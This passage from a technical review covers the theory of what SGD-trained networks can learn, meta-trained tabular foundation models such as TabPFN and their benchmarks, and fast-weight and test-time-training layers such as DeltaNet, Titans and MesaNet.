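Full-batch training is provably no stronger than SQ learning once m is well above Tp · log(1/ρ)/ρ². Tp is now outside the logarithm because later queries can depend on earlier answers about the same data. For the network in the table at 8 bits, this threshold is above 10¹⁹ examples, even without the constant. It is an open question whether full-batch training at a fixed precision could simulate any learner by using more weights or more steps.

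In practice, training usually draws random batches from a fixed training set and uses each example several times. Abbe and colleagues expect similar results for this case but give no proof.

### Floating-point numbers

Abbe and colleagues' model uses values between −1 and 1, spaced ρ apart, and rounds only once, after averaging. It rounds an average within ρ/4 of a multiple of ρ to that multiple. It may round any other average to either of the two neighbouring multiples, and the network has to work in both cases.

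Most computers train networks with floating-point numbers, which are more closely spaced near zero. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, has eight significant bits, so its values are 1/256 apart just above ½ but only 1/131,072 apart near 1/1,000. If it is used to store the fraction of examples that match in a batch of 1,000, it can distinguish one match from two, but not 500 from 501.

This suggests that the extraction procedure might work with larger batches than the 8-bit row of the table allows. The small counts, which identify an example, would stay accurate, while errors in the large counts would slightly bias the choice of the next bit. But this is an inference from the number format, and real computers also round at other stages.

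The effect of rounding depends on when it happens. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) analyses a form of SGD that rounds each example's gradient to r bits before averaging and changes only one weight per step. To learn the parity of a secret subset of positions, it needs at least on the order of √N/2ʳ new examples, where N is the number of possible subsets. With r = 8 and 100 positions, that is about 16,000 examples for subsets of 10 positions and over a trillion for subsets of 50, ignoring constants.

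This limit applies even to batches of one. It does not contradict Abbe and Sandon, because a step that computes only one entry of the gradient gets at most r bits of information from each example. The limit is therefore closer to the earlier one on networks that change too few weights per step.

A network trained in low precision may still be able to store its training set. Many systems multiply 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers but add up the results in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. If those 24 bits gave equally spaced values, as in Abbe and colleagues' model, the condition bρ < 1/8 would allow batches of up to about two million examples. This estimate assumes that the low-precision multiplications haven't removed the differences between examples.

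### Momentum and repeated passes

The thresholds are for plain SGD, so applying them to momentum also requires inference. Momentum would ruin Goel and colleagues' memory layer, but it doesn't destroy information the way averaging a batch does. If each update u is the new gradient plus 0.9 times the previous update, then uₜ − 0.9uₜ₋₁ equals the new gradient. A network designed for momentum could in principle make this correction, within the limits of rounding, whereas no such correction can separate the examples in a batch average.

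Repeated passes can give a network more information than a single pass. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using the same batch just twice can overcome some limits of one-pass SGD. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) explains that the gradient on a reused batch depends on the labels in a nonlinear way, so it need not be limited to correlational queries, which only average the label times some function of the input.

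This benefit can't help with parities, because when a label is always +1 or −1, any function of it is linear in the label. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) also finds the explanation incomplete, since one-pass SGD can achieve the same gain with a modified loss. All three works study how many examples a network needs to find a pattern, but a network doesn't have to store any examples to find a pattern sooner.

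### Single examples in ordinary networks

Researchers often model ordinary training as SQ learning. For example, *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) uses Abbe and colleagues' theorem to convert SGD with suitably large batches into an SQ algorithm. The number of queries is the number of updates times the number of weights.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, warn that the statistical query (SQ) model can be too pessimistic, because it allows the worst possible error in each answer, while the random variation in real gradients can be less harmful. In one of their examples, the label is one of the d input bits. SGD on a suitable two-layer network finds the right bit in about log d steps, but their SQ analysis predicts that the number of examples must grow polynomially with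 d.

Barzilai and Shamir therefore studied SGD directly, with one example per step and no added noise or rounding. They proved that standard SGD on two-layer networks can't learn certain periodic functions, which extend parities to continuous inputs, from polynomially many examples. The result assumes that rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. They expect it to extend to larger batches, which might reduce the number of steps needed but not the number of examples.

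The proof starts from the sum of training inputs, weighted by error signals, that builds up in a network's first layer. On these problems, the error signals contain so little information about the target that the sum behaves much like a random walk, and the weights hardly align with the direction that determines the label.

So small batches and exact arithmetic aren't enough to make a network store its training set in a usable form. Barzilai and Shamir call the network that Abbe and Sandon built for this purpose "extremely unnatural", and Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning works like their own construction.

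## Choosing the learner by hand, by random search or by meta-training

A network that stores its training set also needs a learner to run on it. Abbe and Sandon build the learner into the network as a circuit, so the designer of a parity network must already know that Gaussian elimination, or something like it, solves parities.

Goel and colleagues object that such a network doesn't discover its learning algorithm, which is "hard-coded into the network". Random starting weights couldn't replace design by hand, because a circuit for elimination on 100-bit parities needs about a million gates, which would all have to be wired correctly by chance. The odds against that are a number with millions of digits, and they get worse as the inputs get longer.

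In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon note that a more general circuit could contain a meta-algorithm, which learns anything that some algorithm can learn from dᶜ examples in time dᶜ, for a constant c that the designer picks. Goel and colleagues answer that the designer would then have to build in the search for a learner, which is even harder to write as a circuit than elimination.

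In their own network, the learner is a short rule table whose size doesn't depend on the inputs, so a randomly chosen table has a tiny but fixed probability of being the right one.

### Competing with every short program

Goel and colleagues call their goal Turing-optimality, which requires a learner to do about as well as any other learner with a short program. The requirement in PAC learning is instead a predictor with a small error.

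To define it, fix a number of states s and an exponent k. The competitors are all Turing machines with at most s states that read m examples of d bits and output a predictor within (2dm)ᵏ steps. The learner A receives the same m examples, S, and a further set S′, whose size is polynomial in d, m, 1/ε and 1/δ. For every distribution of examples, it must satisfy

error of A(S, S′) ≤ lowest error of any competitor B(S) + ε

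with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner is Turing-optimal if it runs in polynomial time and does this for all constants s and k. The number of extra examples may follow a different polynomial for each s and k.

Any such learner also PAC-learns every class that is efficiently PAC-learnable, including the parities. It doesn't have to match the best possible predictor. If one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient learner can always match even the best neural network of polynomial size. Short programs are much easier to compete with because there are so few of them. A learning program may take up kilobytes, while the weights of a large model approach terabytes.

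### The number of restarts

To find the learner, Goel and colleagues draw every weight outside the memory layer at random from a fixed list of values, then use SGD to write the examples into W as before. For any learner with s states, the network performs at least as well as that learner with probability at least s^(−c·s²), for some constant c. The exponent contains s² because the filter has on the order of s² weights, and each must take the right value from a set whose size is proportional to s.

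The procedure then restarts many times with new random weights and keeps the network that makes the fewest mistakes on a held-out validation set. For a fixed s, the number of restarts doesn't depend on d or m, so the total time is polynomial.

With c = 1, it would take about 16 restarts to find a machine with two states, 4.3 billion for four states and 10¹⁰⁰ for ten. A computer that had trained a billion networks every second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ restarts.

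The paper's main text in one place gives a lower number of restarts, s^(c·s), which would be only ten billion for ten states. The corrected supplement counts s² weights and puts s² in the exponent, which agrees with the main theorem.

Even c = 1 is optimistic. With the sizes used in the proof, a filter for ten states has about 3 million weights with about 3,800 possible values each, so the guaranteed probability is one in 10 to the power of 11 million. For 100-bit parities, this is no better than wiring the circuit at random, but it has the advantage of staying the same for longer inputs.

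The validation set can be small even when there are many candidates, because the size it needs grows only with the logarithm of their number. About 190,000 examples are enough to pick, with 99% probability, a network within five percentage points of the best of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Computing time would limit the search long before the amount of data did.

### Searching through programs directly

Levin's universal search, from 1973, runs all programs side by side, giving more time to shorter ones, until one produces a solution that passes a check. Goel and colleagues describe a similar method for learning, which they call folklore. It runs every Turing machine of a given size on the training set and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. This procedure is already Turing-optimal, so their theorem adds only that a fairly simple neural network with random starting weights can do the same.

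They dismiss direct search as infeasible in normal programming languages because a random string of code almost never compiles. Rule tables don't have this problem, since every complete table is a valid machine. Their machine has three tape symbols and five possible moves, so a table for ten states has 30 entries with 150 options each. That makes 150³⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible tables, which is too many to try but far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰. The exponent also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, s, instead of s². Searching over random filters is harder because most of them don't simulate any machine.

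In this scheme, SGD only copies the examples, and the restarts choose the learner. Goel and colleagues suggest that exhaustive search may be unavoidable for algorithmic problems, but they also list "using SGD beyond memorization" among the improvements they want.

### From one problem to many

A validation set from a single problem can't show that the network has found a general algorithm. Suppose the secret subset is {1, 3}. A filter that ignores the stored examples and always returns x₁x₃ makes no mistakes on the validation set, so the procedure could select it instead of elimination. On a parity problem with a different secret subset, it would be right half the time.

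Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose testing each filter on several learning problems drawn at random from a distribution, then keeping the filter with the best average performance. This search, which they point out is meta-learning, has to happen only once, because the chosen filter also works on later problems from the same distribution.

In practice, meta-training replaces the random restarts with gradient descent. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes the objective for a network Φ with weights θ as

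J(θ) = E_P E_S E_(x,y) L(Φ_θ(S, x), y).

Here P is a randomly chosen problem, S is a training set drawn from it, (x, y) is one more example from the same problem, and L is the loss. Φ_θ(S, x) replaces A(S)(x), so the weights θ determine the whole learner, whereas in MAML they are only its starting point. Gradient descent on J may not find the best learner, but random restarts, which are guaranteed to find it, would never finish in practice.

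*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context* (Garg, Tsipras and Liang, 2022) tested this approach on simple functions. It trained transformers from scratch on sequences of input–output pairs, with all the pairs in a sequence coming from the same function. When the functions were linear, the trained network learned ones it had never seen from the pairs in its context, and predicted their outputs about as accurately as least squares, the optimal method for that problem.

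Garg and colleagues repeated the experiment with sparse linear functions, decision trees and two-layer neural networks. The transformers matched or beat algorithms designed for each of these problems. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a useful learner, but each class of functions had its own training run, and none produced a general-purpose learner of the kind that Turing-optimality requires.

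### How many training tasks are enough

Meta-training can also produce a network that recalls old tasks instead of learning new ones. Suppose the training tasks are 1,000 parities on 100 bits. A network that stores a list of all 1,000 subsets in its weights needs about ten examples to identify the right one, because each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Elimination needs about 100 examples. If the training sequences are shorter than that, the network with the list has the lower training loss, but it can't learn any subset that isn't on the list.

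The list gets harder to store as the number of tasks grows. Each subset takes 100 bits, so a thousand of them take only 100,000 bits. A network with 10 million weights could store about 360,000 subsets if it memorised 3.6 bits per weight, as Morris and colleagues estimate for GPT-style models. With more training tasks than that, it couldn't do well on all of them by recall alone. This is a rough ceiling. A network might switch to a general method much sooner if one were easy to find, but for parities gradient descent might not find one at all.

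Bayesian averaging describes the same choice more generally. If the training tasks come from a finite list, the best predictor averages the answers from every task on the list, weighting each answer by how well its task fits the examples. If every task is new, it averages over every task the generator could produce. A developer can therefore rule out simple recall by never using a task twice, which is easy if a program generates the tasks.

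### TabPFN and its successors

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this method to tables of data. The network takes in a whole table, with labels for the training rows but not the test rows, and predicts the missing labels in one forward pass without changing its weights.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains the Bayesian reasoning behind meta-training. The ideal prediction averages over every process that could have generated the table, but calculating that average directly usually requires slow sampling for each new dataset. Meta-training avoids this calculation. Suppose the missing label is positive in 70% of the artificial tables consistent with the data the network is given. The loss is then lowest if the network predicts 70%, so training pushes it towards the Bayesian answer.

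The artificial tables come from random causal models. For example, *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that draws a random graph of causes and effects, picks random functions to link the nodes, and sends values through the graph. Some nodes become columns, one becomes the label, and the others stay hidden. The generator then adds noise, missing values and groups of related columns. If a small ensemble of decision trees can't reliably beat predicting the mean, it discards the table and draws another.

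The largest Kumo model has 214 million weights and trained on about 138 million such tables, all newly generated. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise fewer than six bits about each table, far too few to recall it.

The generator still determines what the model can learn to do. Cheng, Gao and colleagues tested this in *TabAbax* (2026) by retraining the model TabICLv2 on tables from an improved generator without changing its architecture. On the TabArena benchmark, this raised the model's Elo rating by 228 points for predicting numbers but only 12 for predicting classes. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about ten times as often as losing.

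The previous version of TabPFN had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions. For *TabPFN-3* (2026), Prior Labs improved how the generator produces oscillations, and the new version handles them well. Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may do worse on real data with a weak signal, because their filter removes tables that are too hard to predict from the training data.

### Limits on table size

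The tables these models can handle have grown a thousandfold in four years. The figures below combine the limits in Prior Labs' TabPFN-3 report and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

| Release | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2022) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

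TabPFN-3 can take 2,000 columns in a table of up to 100,000 rows. The largest Kumo model can process about 150 million cells on one modern chip, such as a million rows with 150 columns. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained on tables of up to 16,384 rows.

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that because the network learns in the forward pass, computation moves from training to prediction. Attention compares every training row with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of rows. Prior Labs measured this growth in its own models above 128,000 rows, where doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the running time.

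Goel and colleagues' network has to repeat this work for each test input, but the tabular models don't. Their training rows exchange information only with one another, so the intermediate results are the same for every test row and the program can save them. For a million rows, TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds to process the training rows once, and the saved results take up 7 gigabytes. Prior Labs reports that each prediction then takes between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds when test rows arrive in batches of 100. These figures are for one pass over the table, but by default the model averages the predictions from eight passes.

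A user can also do without the saved results. Prior Labs offers a tool that trains a small conventional network or a set of decision trees to imitate TabPFN-3 on one dataset. The new model doesn't need the training rows, but it loses some accuracy.

### Benchmark results

For decades, the standard method for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Tabular models now beat them on most benchmarks. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues recorded the following Elo ratings on TabArena, which has 51 datasets, and BeyondArena, which has a more varied set of 142.

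| Method | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 1,781 | 1,274 |
| Causilo | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,561 | 1,170 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,359 | 1,113 |

Both tree methods benefited from tuning for each dataset and from combining several models, while the three tabular models used their default settings. TabFM's lead over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons on TabArena and about 67% on BeyondArena.

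Newer models have moved further ahead. Qu and colleagues report that the largest Kumo model ranks first on both benchmarks and on six others. In Kong and colleagues' tests on TabArena, TabFM beat the strongest version of AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many kinds of model, by about 100 points when predicting classes and 200 when predicting numbers.

BeyondArena is harder partly because its test rows don't always resemble the training rows. They may come from a later period, or from a hospital absent from the training data. The meta-training objective above assumes that S and (x, y) come from the same problem P, so it doesn't train a model to handle such changes. Prior Labs added artificial tables with changes of this kind for TabPFN-3.

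In September 2026, tuned conventional neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on BeyondArena's large datasets and on those where the test rows came from new groups or later periods. TabPFN-3.5 had caught up with the best of these networks on datasets with up to 100,000 rows, so dataset size may explain much of the remaining gap. Prior Labs points out that many of the datasets with later test periods are also large.

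### Which algorithm the trained network runs

A meta-trained network can be an excellent learner even if nobody knows what algorithm it runs. For Garg and colleagues' linear functions, the main candidates are gradient descent, ridge regression and Bayesian averaging. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one gradient step, so a deep transformer could carry out several. Kong and colleagues cite work in which deeper transformers behave more like Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss to converge much faster.

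Ridge regression, Bayesian averaging and gradient descent are hard to tell apart because they often give almost the same answer. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the true weights and the noise both follow normal distributions, it gives exactly the Bayesian average, so both descriptions can be correct. Gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early also favours small weights.

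The differences appear when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. In this example, the inputs' squared values sum to 10 in the strong direction and 0.1 in the weak one, and the penalty is 1. The table gives the share of the least-squares answer that each method reaches.

| Method | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100% | 100% |
| Ridge regression | 91% | 9% |
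| 1 gradient step (η = 1/11) | 91% | 1% |
| 10 gradient steps | 100% | 9% |
| 10 rounds of iterative Newton | 100% | 100% |

With only the strong direction, one gradient step would be indistinguishable from ridge regression. The two differ in the weak direction, but ten gradient steps come close to ridge regression there. Each round of an iterative form of Newton's method doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so ten rounds are equivalent to 1,024 steps. A match with one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, unless the experiment uses very uneven data and compares several layers of the network.

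*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three trained models for tabular data. The models seem to reach their predictions in different ways, although they are about equally accurate. On 49 datasets, TabPFN v2 was right 85.4% of the time, TabICLv2 86.4% and Mitra 86.0%.

TabPFN v2 behaves like a weighted vote. In one late layer, each test row attends mostly to a few training rows. Summing those rows' labels, weighted by attention, gives probabilities that have a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When Biloš and colleagues forced this layer to attend equally to all the training rows, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class. This resembles nearest neighbours with a similarity measure that the network has learned. Mitra also comes closest to a weighted vote, though the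 match is looser.

TabICLv2 behaves as if it averaged the training rows of each class and picked the class whose average is closest to the test row. That rule alone, applied to the network's final representation of the rows, is right 85.4% of the time. The two rules aren't interchangeable, since accuracy is only 47.0% when the weighted vote is applied to TabICLv2 and 52.3% when the class averages are applied to TabPFN v2.

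Biloš and colleagues stress that these rules describe the models' behavior, not their internal computation. Much of the network's computation goes into building the representations that the rules compare, and the rules don't explain how it does this. The rules also work best when there are only a few classes to predict. No simple rule reproduced the predictions of the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers.

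The results are some evidence against the idea that each layer carries out one more step of an optimisation method. Kong and colleagues gave TabFM 24 layers for comparing rows, partly because such a method needs many steps. In TabICLv2, however, removing any one of the 12 corresponding layers lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, and a simple nearest-neighbour method applied to the first layer's output already reached 82.4%. Forcing equal attention in all 12 layers lowered accuracy by 29 points, so the layers do matter together. Biloš and colleagues tested finished models on real tables, so their findings don't establish what transformers do on purely linear problems.

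The fixed number of layers also limits which learners such a network can run. Goel and colleagues' network gets more layers when its learner needs more time, but a tabular model has the same number for a hundred rows as for a million. On a larger table, it can make more comparisons in parallel but can't take more steps in sequence. Goel and colleagues leave open whether any natural way of training transformers is Turing-optimal.

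They also warn that algorithms found by searching through programs would be hard to interpret by default, and risky to use if they don't do what people expect. The same concern applies to learners found by meta-training. Biloš and colleagues used their two rules to predict how the tabular models would fail. Changing the labels of the few training rows that receive the most attention directly corrupts TabPFN v2's vote. TabICLv2 depends on distances to the class averages, so it is vulnerable to distortions that change the distances between values. Both kinds of attack lowered accuracy as predicted, although neither weakness was visible in the models' benchmark scores.

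## Fast weights and test-time training

The tabular models keep their training rows in the context, and their weights stay fixed while they predict. A network can also store its input in some of its own weights as it runs. These fast weights usually return to their starting values after each input, such as a document. In the notation A(S)(x), S is now the earlier part of the input. The slow weights, which come from ordinary training, determine how the network stores and uses S.

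### Schmidhuber's fast weights

In 1987, Hinton and Plaut studied networks in which each connection had two weights with different learning rates, but the same gradient descent trained both. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) traces the modern idea to the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber had a slow network learn to change the weights of a fast network. The slow network reads each input item and outputs the weight changes.

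A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, far too many for another network to output at every step. Schmidhuber instead had the slow network output two vectors of 1,000 numbers each, and used their outer product as the million weight changes.

In today's terms, the slow network multiplies each input xₜ by three trained matrices to get a key kₜ, a value vₜ and a query qₜ. The write and the read are

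Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and yₜ = Wₜqₜ.

The write links the key to the value, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves something close to that value. The write has the same form as a gradient step on a linear layer, with the value in place of the error signal, but it needs no label. During training, backpropagation runs through all the writes and reads, so the slow weights come to produce keys and values that help with later predictions.

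### Linear attention

A transformer's attention layer computes the same three vectors for each token (a word or part of a word). It keeps every key and value in a list that grows with the text. For each query, it takes the dot product with every key and uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, looked at what happens without the softmax. The output is then a plain sum, which we can regroup:

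Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q.

The bracket on the right is Schmidhuber's fast weight matrix. The layer can add each pair to the matrix and then discard the pair without changing the output. Other researchers had already proposed this kind of attention and called it linear attention because its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. Schlag and colleagues showed that, apart from a normalising factor, it is the same as the fast weight operation from the 1990s.

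Without the softmax, therefore, a complete list of pairs has no advantage over a matrix of fixed size. Irie and Gershman conclude that the list is useful only because the softmax can pick out one item from many. They also note that basic linear attention performs much worse than ordinary attention in practice.

### Three ways to write a pair

Adding the outer product is the simplest write rule:

W ← W + vkᵀ.

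The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, first reads what the matrix currently returns for the key and writes only the correction:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

This rule is one gradient step on the squared error ½‖v − Wk‖², with learning rate β. Schlag and colleagues brought it into linear attention, in a model now called DeltaNet, and had the slow weights compute β for each token. When the matrix returns 0 for k, the step is the same as plain addition. The output of Goel and colleagues' network stays at 0 while it writes, so plain addition stores clean copies.

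The third rule chooses the matrix that minimises the total squared error over every pair so far:

W = GH⁻¹, where G = Σ vₜkₜᵀ and H = Σ kₜkₜᵀ.

G is the matrix that plain addition would have stored, and H records how much the keys overlap.

Suppose the network stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and then the value −1 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6.

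With addition, W = 2 · (1, 0) − 1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). Reading with the first key gives 1.4 instead of 2, because the result also includes 0.6 times the second value. Reading with the second key gives 0.2 instead of −1.

With the delta rule and β = 1, the first write gives W = (2, 0). W already returns 1.2 for the second key, so the error is −2.2, and the second write gives (2, 0) − 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, −1.76). W now returns the second value exactly, but the correction has made the first value inaccurate.

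| Rule | W after both writes | Read with (1, 0), correct value 2 | Read with (0.6, 0.8), correct value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | (1.4, −0.8) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Delta rule | (0.68, −1.76) | 0.68 | −1 |
| Least squares | (2, −2.75) | 2 | −1 |

The delta rule would eventually converge to the correct values if it were applied to the pairs repeatedly, but a network normally reads a text only once. A second pass over both pairs brings the first value to 1.52 and a third brings it to 1.83, because each repeat pass leaves 36% of the error, which is the square of the overlap.

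For comparison, softmax attention keeps both pairs. If it multiplies the scores by 10 before the softmax, it reads back 1.95 and −0.95, and a larger factor brings these values closer to the stored ones.

### Capacity and overwriting

Least squares recovered both values because there were only two keys, in two dimensions. If the network also stores the value 1 under a third key, (0, 1), the least-squares matrix becomes (1.1, −0.2). It returns 1.1, 0.5 and −0.2 for the three keys instead of the stored values 2, −1 and 1, spreading the error over all three. The delta rule returns 0.68, 1.21 and 1, which gets the newest pair right at the expense of the second.

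If keys have *d* dimensions, a matrix can in general return arbitrary values exactly for at most *d* keys. The language models discussed below often have 128-dimensional keys and read thousands of tokens, although each layer has several such matrices. *Direct access attention* (2026) points out that the delta rule removes interference between key-value pairs but does not increase the number of pairs a matrix can store.

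The limit is looser if the read-out only has to be closer to the right answer than to any other. For d-dimensional inputs and outputs, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) finds that a matrix can then store p pairs as long as p log p is at most about d²/2. With d = 128, that would be roughly 1,160 pairs, but the formula is for large d and assumes the best possible matrix, which a single pass of writes may not find.

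*DeltaNet-PC* (2026) tested write rules by having a network store a sequence, sometimes with repeated elements, and then recite it. Of the three rules, only recursive least squares, which updates the least-squares solution one pair at a time, gave perfect recall, provided the sequence was no longer than the memory's dimension. With 512 items and 256 dimensions, recall declined gradually.

When the values follow a linear rule, the matrix can reproduce any number of pairs, even beyond the limit, because it stores the rule and not the pairs. If the third value in the example had been −2.75, the matrix (2, −2.75) would have returned it before the network had seen it. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) analyses a related memory and describes it, once over capacity, as "no longer a table but an *online linear regressor*". With that memory's delta rule, replaying the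 pairs at random averages old and new ones, while presenting them in sequence overwrites the old ones in favour of the latest.

Several designs try to control what the network loses. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, two widely used recurrent models, multiply the old matrix by a number below 1 before each write, so that old pairs fade. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) tracks how certain the memory is in each key direction and limits overwriting where the evidence is strong. It reports better language modelling than the delta-rule models it was compared with. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) supplements the matrix with exact copies of the pairs that needed the largest corrections.

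### A small model as the state

A matrix of fast weights is a linear model, and the delta rule trains it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, generalised this to any model f with weights W. For each token x, a test-time training layer takes a gradient step on

‖f(k; W) − v‖²

and then outputs f(q; W). Training W on the text is the inner loop, as in MAML, and ordinary training of the slow weights is the outer loop. Since the slow weights produce the keys and values, the outer loop in effect chooses the problem on which the inner model trains.

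Sun and colleagues proved that linear attention and softmax attention are special cases of their framework. The result is linear attention, which compresses its examples into W, if f is linear, W starts at zero and every gradient is computed at that starting point. The result is softmax attention, which keeps its examples, if f is a kernel average over all the stored pairs, a soft form of nearest neighbours.

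Computing every gradient at the starting weights is fast because a chip can compute them all at once, but then no update can correct an earlier one. Updating after each token allows corrections but is slow. Sun and colleagues compromised by updating after each block of 16 tokens. In a model with 125 million weights, this lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any of their changes. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

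They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights with either a linear f or a two-layer network as the inner model. On books, both kinds kept improving their predictions up to 32,000 tokens of context, as a transformer did, while the recurrent model Mamba stopped improving after about 16,000. For the same amount of computation, the two-layer network did worse than the linear model on short texts but better on long ones, where it could use its larger capacity. It was also slow because it had to move more data in and out of the chip's memory.

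### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) treats the size of the gradient as a measure of surprise, so the worse the memory predicts a value, the more it changes. A surprising event can be followed by important details that aren't surprising, so Titans adds momentum, which carries part of each update to the following tokens. It also shrinks the old weights by an amount that depends on the input. Momentum and weight decay would ruin the rows of Goel and colleagues' memory layer, but Titans can use both because its memory is a summary, and no later computation has to find an individual example in it.

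Behrouz and colleagues combined this memory with attention over a limited window. They report that Titans works on inputs of more than two million tokens and finds single facts in long texts more accurately than the models they compared it with. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the system and confirmed that the memory helps when the model has to process its input in chunks. However, updating the memory with the rest of the network frozen wasn't enough for meaningful learning at test time, so the slow weights apparently have to learn how to use the memory.

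### MesaNet

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models on the least-squares rule. Each layer keeps G and H up to date, with gradual forgetting and a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. It doesn't compute W at all. For each query, it solves a system of linear equations to find H⁻¹q and multiplies the result by G. The solver, called conjugate gradient, improves its answer step by step, and the layer can stop once the answer is accurate enough. This cut the average from 30 steps to about 9 without hurting the predictions.

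von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that combines information across tokens. On questions about facts in the context, the scores were:

| Layer | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 37.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5% |
| DeltaNet | 40.5% |
| Attention over the last 1,024 tokens | 40.8% |
| MesaNet | 41.8% |
| Full attention | 52.3% |

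So the best possible linear memory closed only a small part of the gap to a model that keeps every pair. Results were mixed when the models had to learn a pattern from examples. Given 100 examples of unscrambling words, MesaNet scored 10.1% and the transformer 7.0%, both low scores. The transformer was better at learning to translate.

The models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, MesaNet kept working, about as well as Gated DeltaNet, while the transformer's predictions broke down. But a transformer that could see only the last 1,024 tokens did as well as MesaNet and sometimes better. Good perplexity on a long text is therefore weak evidence that a model remembers the beginning.

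### End-to-end test-time training

The inner loss in these layers measures how well keys predict values, which is only a stand-in for the model's real task. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* instead trains the fast weights directly on predicting the next token. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a gradient step on those tokens, changing only the MLPs (the small two-layer networks between the attention layers) in the last quarter of the model. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so the fast weights have to store any information the model keeps from earlier text.

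Meta-training prepares the starting weights for these steps, much as in MAML, with each training text treated as a task. In a small test model without attention, the same updates hardly helped when they started from ordinary weights, but starting from meta-trained weights brought the model's performance close to that of full attention.

A model with 3 billion weights had a slightly lower loss than a full-attention transformer at every context length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it processed text 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. Training was 3.4 times slower on 8,000-token texts because it requires gradients of gradients. Performance on longer texts also depended on the amount of writable memory. Updating six layers of a 24-layer model was enough to keep up with full attention, but updating one or three was not.

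However, much of the lead over full attention came from the early tokens, and the lead existed before the first gradient step. The paper suggests that the starting weights can specialise in the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest.

The same models also had to find a passkey hidden somewhere in a long text. This table gives the share they found:

| Length of text (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
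|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 8,000-token window, no fast weights | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet with the same window | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| End-to-end test-time training | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |

The scores in the lower three rows almost exactly match the chance that a randomly placed passkey falls within the last 8,000 tokens, which is 50% for 16,000 tokens and 6% for 128,000. The gradient steps improved the model's predictions but seem to have stored nothing retrievable about the passkey. This contrasts with the results for Titans, which the paper didn't test. It did test a similar design, which found only 1% of passkeys at the longest length.

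### Adding fast weights to existing language models

Most of these systems need training from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed how to add fast weights to an already trained language model, which makes it some of the most practical work of 2026. The method turns the last matrix in some of the model's MLPs into fast weights. After each block of 512 to 1,024 tokens, the model adds outer products to each of these matrices.

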